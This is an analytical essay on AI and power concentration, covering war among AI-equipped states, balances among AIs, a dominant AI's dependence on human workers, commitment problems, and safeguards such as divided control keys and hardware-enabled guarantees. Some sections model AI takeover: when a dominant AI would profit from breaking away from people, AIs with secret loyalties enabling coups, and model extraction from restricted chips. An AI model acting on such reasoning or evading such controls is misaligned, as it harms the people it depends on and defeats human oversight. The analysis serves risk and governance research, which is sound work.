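It is unclear how much warning workers would get. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and AIs, shows two ways people could lose their jobs. Firms may reduce the human share of their workforce little by little, or an industry may replace its human firms all at once when production by AI becomes cheaper. Unemployment might also rise gradually at first and spike later. In that case, the early job losses would be a warning, but people might judge the danger by the gradual rise and act too late.

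### War between powers with AI

Competition between governments could end in war even if their AIs obeyed every order. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the people in charge of the first AGIs will probably train them to follow instructions. Unless someone prevents it, more and more groups will then control self-improving AIs. One group could order its AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and design new weapons until it found some that worked.

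The essay compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. Everyone would be better off at peace, but each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. Because the first to attack probably wins, the most ruthless player has an advantage over those who hope for peace.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on the number of powers. If each power had a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching such an attack in any year, independently of the others, nine powers would have a 36 percent chance of at least one attack in 50 years, and a hundred powers would have a 99 percent chance. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* therefore treats the nuclear standoff as a limited precedent, since it has had only nine participants. It suggests that a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could survive for a time, but not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways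 to coordinate.

The argument depends heavily on the first attacker winning. If the victim's missiles survive, the attacker must expect retaliation, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Secret factories would also need land, power and materials that rivals might notice. The danger is greatest if AI makes weapons that are cheap, easy to hide and effective enough to prevent retaliation.

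Deterrence can also cause a war that nobody wants. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise to answer any attack with annihilation. In one version, a system malfunctions and retaliates automatically. In the other, it misinforms the officers who decide. Everyone dies in both. An officer can catch such an error, as Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983 when he correctly judged that a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles was false. But an officer might find it harder to doubt an AI that explained its false alarm persuasively.

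### Will one power eventually win?

Lasting rivalry is possible, but it seems more likely that a single power would eventually win. For rivalry to last, hostile states would have to keep large armies and aim missiles at one another through every future advance in AI, and later in space. Either no side could ever gain enough of a lead to disarm the rest, or every side that did would have to choose not to use it. The winner could be a state that won a war, a misaligned AI, or a coalition whose members agreed to let AIs enforce the peace. It might leave other countries to govern themselves in everything except weapons and advanced AI.

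The argument is strong if the chance of such a change stays roughly constant and the change is permanent. If the chance were 5 percent in each decade, the probability of a single power emerging would be 40 percent within a century and 92 percent within five centuries. But if the chance started at 5 percent and halved every decade, perhaps because states learned to trust or inspect one another, the total would never exceed about 10 percent. France and Germany are still separate states, but a war between them now seems almost unimaginable. Rivals can therefore stop being hostile without submitting to one ruler.

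German history shows that many small powers can consolidate into a few, and that former enemies can join the same alliance. In 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 more or less sovereign states. The same territory now has about seven, nearly all of them in both the European Union and NATO.

It doesn't show that a few powers will shrink to one. A united Germany was strong enough to frighten its neighbours, but coalitions defeated it in two world wars. NATO's members still command their own armies and can refuse to fight. The trend also isn't always toward fewer states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up. Many of the new states are very weak, though, so the increase isn't evidence of military equality.

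A system of many powers can last even if some of its members are destroyed. European states fought and traded with one another for centuries without any of them conquering all the others, which supports the view that many powers can last. But Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, and there was no Polish state from 1795 to 1918, although Europe still had several great powers. People living among superintelligent AIs would care much more about avoiding Poland's fate than about how many powers there were.

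Plankton are an even older example. Many species have shared the oceans for a very long time, which shows that competition need not end with one winner. But no species of plankton can redesign itself in a month or plan the removal of its competitors. Systems that still exist are also a biased sample. We mostly see the ones that settled into some kind of balance, because the others collapsed or turned into something else. If we judge from the survivors, we will overestimate how often a new mixture of competitors finds a balance, especially one in which all the original members survive.

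The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that a single power seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. A world government is easier to describe than a lasting balance of power, which depends on the way many agents respond to one another. Similarly, it is easier to describe a planner who sets every price than to explain how millions of buyers and sellers arrive at a price. This weakens any argument that relies on being unable to picture the alternative, as the case for an eventual winner partly does. But it only explains why people might overestimate the chance of a single power, and doesn't show that they have.

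### Russell's forecast

In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell could see no alternative either. He predicted that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseen occurs", the world would have a single government or would have suffered a catastrophe that ended human life or destroyed much of the population. He expected the quarrel between the Soviet Union and the West to become an atomic war once the Soviet Union had a large store of atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did build a large store, but the century ended without an atomic war or a world government.

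Russell seems to have underestimated people's ability to adapt. Leaders came to accept that nobody could win a nuclear war, and in 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Another explanation is that military technology changed less than he expected. In 2000 hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody had a reliable defence against a large missile attack. If AI restarts rapid progress in weapons, he may have been wrong only about the date. But this explanation doesn't fit very well, because hydrogen bombs, first tested in 1952, were far more powerful than the atomic bombs he knew, and he expected war even without much further progress.

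One failed forecast is only limited evidence. Suppose we had thought it equally likely that the true chance of one of Russell's outcomes by 2000 was 90 percent or 50 percent. Since none of them happened, we should now give the 90 percent figure a probability of only 17 percent, so his near-certainty looks like a mistake. But if we had instead thought 50 percent and 10 percent equally likely, the 50 percent figure would still have a probability of 36 percent, so we can't tell whether the world was fairly safe or just lucky.

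By 2000 the United States had no serious military or economic rival, so some people think the forecast was half right. But Russia and China could still have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, which is the kind of rivalry that matters here, and the American lead shrank within a quarter of a century. This suggests that a large lead is not enough to make dominance permanent, at least for a country that doesn't try to disarm its rivals.

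### How a balance among AIs could last

A population of AIs could reach a lasting balance even if the strongest could defeat any other one by itself, because the weaker AIs could unite against it. Without such an alliance, a leader that grows faster because it is larger should eventually overwhelm its rivals. Both outcomes occur in strategy games like *Civilization*. An early lead against the computer usually grows until victory is certain, but human opponents often prevent this because they see the danger and join forces against the leader. After several rounds of diplomacy, the game may settle into two alliances of almost equal strength.

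A world of competing AIs can last only if several conditions hold. The AIs must start close together, and self-improvement must bring diminishing returns or take longer than the gap between first and second place. The leader must be unable to turn a brief advantage into a crippling attack, for example by breaking into its rivals' computers and corrupting their models. Later, it must also be unable to stop them from launching spacecraft and claiming resources beyond Earth. Training a new model currently takes months, which makes a balance more likely in a close race. That would change if AIs could improve themselves without a new training run.

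The coalition also has to form in time. Suppose the leader has 30 percent of the world's power and seven rivals have 10 percent each. If the leader's power grows 10 percent faster than theirs each year, the rivals have almost nine years before the leader is stronger than all of them together. If it doubles relative to theirs every year, they have about 15 months. Coalitions may also form more easily in games than among real rivals, because players can see one another's strength on a map and usually care only about winning, while a real rival might prefer to sell the leader computer chips than join a coalition against it.

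A lasting balance of power among AIs would help people in one way. If a new AI turned out to have bad goals, it would be one power among many, and developers could learn from the mistake before building the next. But the defences that stop a bad AI from overpowering the others would also protect it from being removed by a good one, so bad AIs would remain as competitors. If the good AIs grew even slightly more slowly because they spent some resources on people, their share of power would keep shrinking until the only AIs left in the balance were ones that had no use for people.

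## Would a dominant agent still need other people or AIs?

An agent that nobody can defeat may still depend on others. Suppose an AI could beat every army and every other AI, but people still ran the power stations that supplied its data centres. They could not defeat it by force, but it would soon stop working if they all stayed at home. An agent could become dominant many years before it became self-sufficient, and its need for people might protect them during those years.

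Human rulers have always had such needs, because nobody is strong enough to subdue a country alone.

### Rulers and the people who obey them

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people so easily govern the many. He concluded that because the governed always have more force, government rests "on opinion only", even under the most despotic and military rulers. A Roman emperor might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he needed his guards to do it and had to persuade them.

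Hume used "opinion" to mean more than popularity. *David Hume*, a synopsis of four of his essays, lists the beliefs that government is generally useful and that certain people have a right to rule, along with beliefs about who has a right to property. These beliefs protect people against some abuses more than others. In another essay, Hume observed that a sultan could take any individual's life but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to threaten his subjects' lives.

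*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, models this kind of dependence with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler must keep, which may be a few dozen officers in a military regime and around half the voters in a democracy.

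The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. With a budget of $1 billion, a ruler can give $10 million to each of 100 supporters, but only $100 to each of ten million. A ruler who needs ten million supporters therefore does better to build roads and schools that all of them can use. Supporters are also more loyal if they are easy to replace. If a challenger would pick 100 supporters from a selectorate of a million, someone who deserts the ruler has about a one in 10,000 chance of being picked.

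The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of the book's results disappear after properly adjusting for how democratic each country is. Large coalitions and democracy usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The model is still useful as a warning about AI. If machines do more of a ruler's work, the winning coalition may shrink to a few engineers and officers, who could become very rich while everyone else loses their protection.

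### States that live on oil

A rentier state gets much of its income from a source such as oil exports, so it has little need to tax its people. According to rentier-state theory, its ruler also needs their consent less. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this to AI and suggests that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Binder offers no data for the political part of this claim, that rulers would need less consent, and political scientists disagree about it.

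Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known evidence in favour. Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income. This might be because oil lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, or because it pays for police and soldiers, or both.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. Several Gulf monarchies were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some from 1800, and found no general tendency for growing reliance on oil to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil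 industries in the 1970s. They found the harmful effect again when they looked at the period after that.

The evidence better supports the idea that oil helps autocrats stay in power than the idea that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one. This suggests that a country with strong institutions might also stay democratic as it automates, at least for a time.

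But oil states still need people. In 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the country's exports, which helped bring down the Shah despite his large army. Automated wells would have kept pumping through the strike. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of new spending on its people. It may have been generous because it feared a revolt, so we can learn little from its behaviour about how a ruler would treat people who could neither strike nor rebel.

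### Replacing soldiers and officials

Seizing power normally requires many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

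They describe several ways this could happen, and in each the danger comes from people with obedient AIs. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AIs that obey him rather than the law. A developer could give AIs a secret loyalty that remains when other institutions adopt them. A small group could also keep the best AIs to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

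*Liberty by Design* calls human refusals "implicit guardrails". Employees can turn down illegal tasks or tell the public about them, and an institution fails if enough of its staff leave. But the paper's claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians is too confident. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government sent other units instead.

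Refusal works only if enough people refuse at the same time, so replacing even some of them with AIs could make it much less effective. Suppose a coup needs at least eight of ten army units, and each unit independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The plotters then have about a 38 percent chance of getting enough units. If AIs that always obey replace five of the units, the plotters need only three of the other five, and their chance rises to about 84 percent.

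A ruler who replaces people with AIs becomes dependent on the AIs instead. In the discussion under *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argues that a human coup of this kind would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to seize power, since the ruler would have to trust them and could no longer easily use people to control them. Hume's emperor had the same problem with his guards. This dependence protects the public only if the AIs would refuse to harm the public, which depends on how developers train them and what rules they build in.

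A dominant AI might need other AIs too, for instance to run factories or guard data centres. It could avoid most of the risk of disobedience by using copies of itself, provided the copies shared its goals. People would be harder to replace, because much of what they do for it is physical.

### What an AI needs from people today

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a demanding test of independence in January 2026. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the robots that did the repairs. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

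The table gives rough guesses at how soon today's AIs would suffer if people stopped doing each kind of work.

| Need | What people do | When the AIs would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deliver fuel, run power stations, mend the grid | Hours to weeks |
| Repairs | Replace broken chips, pumps and cables | Weeks to months |
| New chips | Run chip factories and build their machines | Years |
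| Materials | Mine, refine and transport them | Months to years |
| Know-how | Solve problems that no manual covers | At the next unfamiliar fault |
| Obedience | Guard sites and carry out orders | As soon as someone resists |

If a tenth of the AIs' chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59 percent would still work after five years and 35 percent after ten. Unlike power workers, chip engineers therefore can't stop an AI quickly. But it would probably be harder for an AI to learn to supply its own chips than its own electricity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would keep a leader dependent on several governments for longer.

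In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview with Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them. Lee points out that these people can't all live in one place. If an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

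Even 50 million people would be less than 1 percent of the world's population. An AI that needed only those people would have a reason to keep them alive, along with the farmers and doctors who supported them, but no such reason to look after everybody else. The others would be safe only if the essential workers were willing to strike on their behalf. Such a strike would be hard to organise across dozens of countries, especially if the AI could read the workers' messages.

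Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Caribbean sugar planters depended entirely on enslaved workers and treated them with extreme brutality. Cotra thinks AIs could control the world while still relying on people for physical tasks. She and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do, though Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Once an AI needs only a few thousand people, it may be able to coerce that many or find enough volunteers.

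### How quickly could machines take over?

Factories have started to make humanoid robots in quantity, but few do factory work. The market research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). More than 60 percent of these were for entertainment, research and data collection, and only 13 percent, or about 2,900 robots, were for manufacturing.

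Forecasters have been too cautious so far. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted that 38,000 humanoid robots would ship each year by 2030, but Counterpoint Research already expects more than 50,000 to ship in 2026. The research firm IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 by 2030. Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AgiBot took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026).

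If robot shipments grew by the same percentage each year, from 50,000 in 2026 to 2.6 million in 2035, manufacturers would make about seven million robots over those ten years. If shipments doubled every year, they would make about 51 million. A robot that worked around the clock could do the work of about four people working 40-hour weeks, so even seven million robots might do the work of nearly 30 million people. That assumes the robots are as capable as people and hardly ever break down, which isn't true of today's robots.

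Lee doubts this will change soon. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick things up without crushing them, and a robot with an elbow motor that wears out every week is useless to most businesses. He expects companies to prefer a cheap specialised machine that does nearly all of a job, with a person doing the rest. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge has never been written down.

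Cotra replies that AI companies badly need more chips, so there is a lot of money in training AIs to do the engineers' work. She adds that more capable AIs could work out missing steps by experiment. She puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at more than half. Lee puts it at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

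Binder is closer to Cotra. He used the US government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. In his model, physical output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years when he included construction delays. Growth is this fast because the economy can build more workers and put most of its output into expansion. A $30,000 robot that replaced a worker paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

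The transition from today's economy would be slower. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. These timelines start when an AI arrives that can do any cognitive work people can do, and Binder doesn't think current systems are close to that.

Binder's answer to Lee about hands is fairly persuasive. People with simple split-hook prostheses can farm and weld, so a clever AI might manage with crude grippers. His answer about know-how is weaker. His tables record what a chip factory buys, but they can't show how long a new workforce would take to learn to run it.

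A dominant AI could also still depend on people while production grew rapidly. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. But as long as those tasks were essential, the people who did them could halt production. He also thinks the boom might at first draw more people into factories, so an AI's need for people could rise before it fell.

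Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three levels of automation. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep it going without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only makes a computer play worse. People can stop AI production by striking until it reaches adequacy. After that, a strike can only slow production down, though it could still hurt the AIs badly until production reaches supremacy.

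There may also be routes that don't need humanoid robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. First AIs direct human labour, then machines reproduce without people, and finally manufacturing becomes atomically precise. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Nobody has built anything like the machines in the last phase, so it would be rash to rely on them in a forecast, but it would also be rash to assume that a superintelligent AI could not invent them.

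Cotra and Lee's dates include the time needed to develop better AI. A dominant agent would already have that AI, along with whatever robots and automated factories people had built by then. So it might need only a few years to replace people, even if self-sufficiency is decades away today.

### When breaking away pays

Invented numbers can show how replacement time affects an agent's choice. Suppose a dominant agent would gain 10 units a year if it no longer had to provide for people. If it broke with them now, it would lose 90 units a year until it had replaced them, because of blackouts and missing parts. It cares about the next 100 years. Breaking away pays if

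yearly gain × years left after replacement > yearly loss × years replacement takes

If replacement takes five years, the agent gains 10 × 95 = 950 and loses 90 × 5 = 450, so it breaks away. If replacement takes 20 years, it gains 800 and loses 1,800, so it keeps cooperating. It breaks even at ten years, where the gain and the loss are both 900.

In general, breaking away stops being worthwhile when replacement takes longer than the break-even time, gH/(g + l), where g is the yearly gain, l the yearly loss and H the horizon. The table shows this break-even time with the gain fixed at 10.

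| Horizon | Yearly loss of 90 | Yearly loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 100 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 years | 100 years | 200 years |

A dominant agent is more likely to break away from the people or AIs it depends on if it can replace them quickly or has a longer planning horizon. A human dictator may have 20 years left to rule, while an AI could plan for thousands. Stockpiles of chips and partly automated power stations would also make a break easier by reducing the agent's yearly loss during the replacement. Impatience makes a break less likely. An agent with no fixed horizon that values each year 5 percent less than the year before would break away only if replacement took about two years or less.

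The calculation is too optimistic for people in one respect, because it assumes the agent either breaks away now or never does. Suppose replacing people would take 20 years today, but ordinary progress in robotics shortens this by a year every year. Breaking away now would cost the agent 1,000 units overall. If it cooperated for 15 years first, it would come out 350 ahead, and if it waited all 20 years, it would gain 800 and lose nothing. An agent with no rival has little reason to hurry, so its best plan may be to keep cooperating while people build the machines that could replace them.

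People could refuse to build them, but competition between companies makes that unlikely. A threat to stop work is also hard to carry out when people depend on the same power stations as the AI, because they would have to endure the blackout longer than it could.

None of this applies to an agent that wants people to do well, since it would gain nothing or lose by abandoning them. An agent's dependence on people matters most as protection when the agent has other goals, and it protects people only while they are slow to replace.

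### Trade instead of force

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that trade could give such an agent a lasting reason to stay at peace with people. People can shut down an AI with goals they dislike, and the AI may be able to attack them to prevent that, so each side has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that the AIs could get much of what they wanted by working for people and trading with them.

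Some invented payoffs show how trade could help. Each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 7, neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. Either might still attack out of fear, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful.

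People could still have something to trade with an AI that was better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or repair ten machines, while a person can write one report or repair one machine. Each repair takes the AI as long as writing ten reports. If the AI gives a person five reports in exchange for a repair, it saves time, and the person gets five reports for an hour's work instead of one.

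But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the example, the AI needs the person's help because its own time is scarce. If it can buy more robots, it won't pay a person more for a repair than it would cost to have a robot do it. Binder's $30,000 robot would cost about $1.14 an hour over three years of continuous work, not counting electricity and maintenance. If it worked ten times as fast as a person, an hour of human work would be worth about 11 cents. Someone who earned that little could starve despite having a comparative advantage. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but most were no longer worth their feed, so the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about three million in 1960.

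Unlike horses, people can own things, and those with land or shares might live well without wages. Salib and Goldstein's proposal could help protect them, because AIs that relied on property law would have some reason to uphold it. The argument is more convincing for AIs that still need courts to enforce their contracts than for one that no court could overrule. A dominant AI could compare what it gains by trading with people to what it could gain by taking their land and energy. If trade were worth 1 unit a year and the land and energy 5, it would need some other reason not to take them.

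Trade is much safer for people who sell something a stronger party can't take, such as skills they can withhold, than for people who own something the stronger party wants more than it wants to trade with them. By the 1820s the Cherokee farmed, traded with their American neighbours and had a written constitution, and they held their land under treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over that land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 American soldiers forced most of the Cherokee who remained there to leave.

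## Can an agent be bound by rules before it becomes dominant?

The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, but the United States became strong enough to ignore them. Any agent that expects to become dominant has a related commitment problem. It may want others to trust its promises, and may even mean them, but it cannot make them believable because everyone can see that nobody will be able to enforce them later.

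### A war that both sides would rather avoid

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon used this problem to explain why two states might fight even if they understood each other perfectly. For example, two states might have to divide one unit of something valuable, such as the income from a disputed territory, in each of ten periods. If they go to war, the winner takes everything from then on, and the war costs each side 0.1 units. One state has a 50 percent chance of winning in the first period, but only a 5 percent chance from the second period on.

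If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the ten units minus the cost of the war:

10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9

If it waits, the rising state can at best let it have the whole of the first unit. After that, the rising state has no reason to offer more than the declining state could expect from fighting, so waiting is worth

1 + (9 × 0.05 − 0.1) = 1.35

The declining state therefore attacks. The rising state would rather split all ten units evenly, which would give each side 5, because it too can expect only 4.9 from an immediate war. But it can't credibly promise an even split. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) works out the most that a rising state can credibly promise. Here, the rising state could expect 9 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 8.45 units from a war in the second period, so it would never settle for less. That leaves at most 0.55 for the declining state from then on, which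 would make waiting worth at most 1.55.

According to Powell, bargaining fails when the rising side's power grows by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Here, the rising state's expected gain from a war grows by 3.55 units, from 4.9 to 8.45, while peace saves the two states only 0.2 units together.

A slower change could keep the peace. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, waiting would be worth up to 4.95, slightly more than fighting. Heavier losses from war could also deter it, but they would have to rise from 0.1 to at least 4 units, or 40 percent of everything at stake, as they easily could in a nuclear war.

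The declining state in this argument fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no attack. Fearon thinks this fear helps explain the war in 1914, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia was growing stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon considers such a promise too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to a race for superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it, mostly because of commitment problems.

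The states in Fearon's model always want as much as they can get. An agent that cared about keeping its word might give up the extra units, and others could then rely on its promise if they could tell that it cared. Anyone who can't count on the agent caring needs something that enforces the promise.

### England after 1688

England's kings could not make believable promises to their lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. When the year was up he paid the interest but not the loan, and the lenders weren't repaid until 1628. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, made the government's promises believable. The new king couldn't raise taxes without Parliament or dismiss judges who ruled against him. The Bank of England, founded in 1694,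 couldn't lend him money without Parliament's consent.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the 1730s. Lenders were offering much more money at lower rates, which suggests they had come to trust the government.

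North and Weingast say that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reasons to keep to it after agreeing to it. William had two such reasons. Parliament had helped to dethrone two kings within 40 years, so he had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

Neither reason would restrain a dominant agent. Nobody could remove it, and it would need Parliament's money only if it had no other income. William needed so much money because he had a rival in France. In the 1630s, higher customs duties brought Charles I close to balancing his budget, which would have let him rule without calling Parliament. North and Weingast also describe medieval kings who mostly honoured their debts but mistreated their lenders after finding another source of funds. Edward I, for example, seized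 the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. An AI company's owner might likewise respect its engineers' rights until AIs could do their work.

Critics doubt that the constitution achieved as much as North and Weingast claim. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. David Stasavage argues that lenders' confidence depended on which party controlled Parliament, since many of the government's creditors supported the Whigs. Hough and Grier, in *England*, object that North and Weingast ignored the causes of the revolution, and point to an alliance between merchants and the navy that had developed since 1600.

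If the critics are right, the rules held largely because people with money and ships wanted them to. This makes the English example less encouraging for AI, because an AI company could copy the rules without anything like the balance of forces that upheld them.

### Dividing control of the leading project

A constitution might work better inside the dominant agent. If that agent is a state or a company, its members may still be able to stop one another, even though no outsider can stop them all.

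A leading AI project could, for example, give keys to five officials and require three of them to agree before anyone could change the AI's instructions. If each official independently had a 20 percent chance of supporting an abuse, at least three would support it about 6 percent of the time. Requiring all five keys would cut that chance to 0.03 percent. But if each official had a 90 percent chance of approving a necessary correction, all five would approve it only 59 percent of the time.

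This protection doesn't rely on foreign rivals, so it could survive dominance. It would fail if one person chose all the key holders, or if the AI obeyed whoever controlled its servers. Formal authority proved weak at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as it had the right to do, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back under a mostly new board. The employees had influence because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. If AIs did their jobs, the outcome of such a dispute might depend on which side the AIs obeyed.

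Dividing control also protects insiders better than outsiders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, discusses the locks that prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation. These locks can stop a rogue officer, but not the military as a whole.

They also suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force, and show how easily a law's wording could fail to cover a new weapon. A 2014 bill, which never became law, defined a significant armed conflict as combat "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An AI attack that involved no soldiers and ended in an afternoon might not have counted.

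### AIs that refuse orders

AIs that refused certain orders could restrain a government even if all its officials agreed on those orders. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents describing how developers want their AIs to behave. At the least, this would signal good intentions. If it worked perfectly and covered every American AI, the United States would be unable to use AI to destroy another state, whatever its leaders wanted, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

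Training AIs to refuse illegal orders might protect people less than it seems to, because a dominant agent may be able to change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliamentary approval. An AI that followed whatever laws were in force would have had little reason to disobey him after that.

Developers could instead train AIs to uphold certain principles even if the law changed, but the AIs would still have to interpret those principles. The American government justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme partly as helping to defend another country. An AI told to respect sovereignty might accept a similar excuse for a much larger attack.

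Patell and Guest acknowledge several other difficulties. People often get AIs to do things their developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's weights (its trained parameters) can cheaply undo much of this training. An AI that refused to design weapons might still do research that helped someone else design them.

An AI might also help build a successor that would obey any order. To prevent this, each AI would have to refuse to work on a successor unless that successor would refuse the same things it does. But this would make the AIs harder to correct. If the first one had a mistaken idea of sovereignty, its developers might be unable to fix the mistake in later ones, and a dictator could use the same method to preserve his own principles indefinitely.

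AIs' refusals can restrain a dominant state only until it can retrain or replace them. That might take a long time if AIs already did most of the state's technical work and refused to help with this. If the dominant agent is itself an AI that is unwilling to harm people, nobody has to enforce that restraint, because it comes from the AI's own motives. This is a great advantage if developers can reliably produce such motives.

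### Chips that need several countries' approval

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building the restrictions into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip that can monitor all data going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The guarantee processor could block a large training run until several countries had approved it. It could also stop the AI chip from working unless somebody installed an update about every three months.

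Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect countries to use such a veto rarely. It would mainly serve to give those falling behind some bargaining power to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. This fits Fearon's observation that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength. In the example with ten periods, a veto that guaranteed the weaker state half of every unit would leave each state with 5 instead of 4.9.

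The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large share of the participating countries had signed the change, so no country could rewrite the rules alone. But a country with its own factories could go back to making ordinary chips. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 600,000 chips and the country can make 50,000 a month. It would be ready in a year. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed every six months, it would be ready in six months, with 300,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that a gradual exit like this would give other countries a chance to react. Those countries would still need a way to stop the leader.

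A country that cheated in secret would be more dangerous. If it found a flaw that let it unlock its own chips, it could refuse to sign any changes to the rules while everyone else's chips kept enforcing the existing ones. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in the one unrestricted country, and that the possibility might deter other countries from joining.

A veto on training also does little to constrain an AI that already exists. If it could improve itself without another large training run, it wouldn't need anyone's approval. It might also escape the restricted chips, since Aarne and Petrie note that extracting a powerful model might require breaking into only one device. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is technically feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

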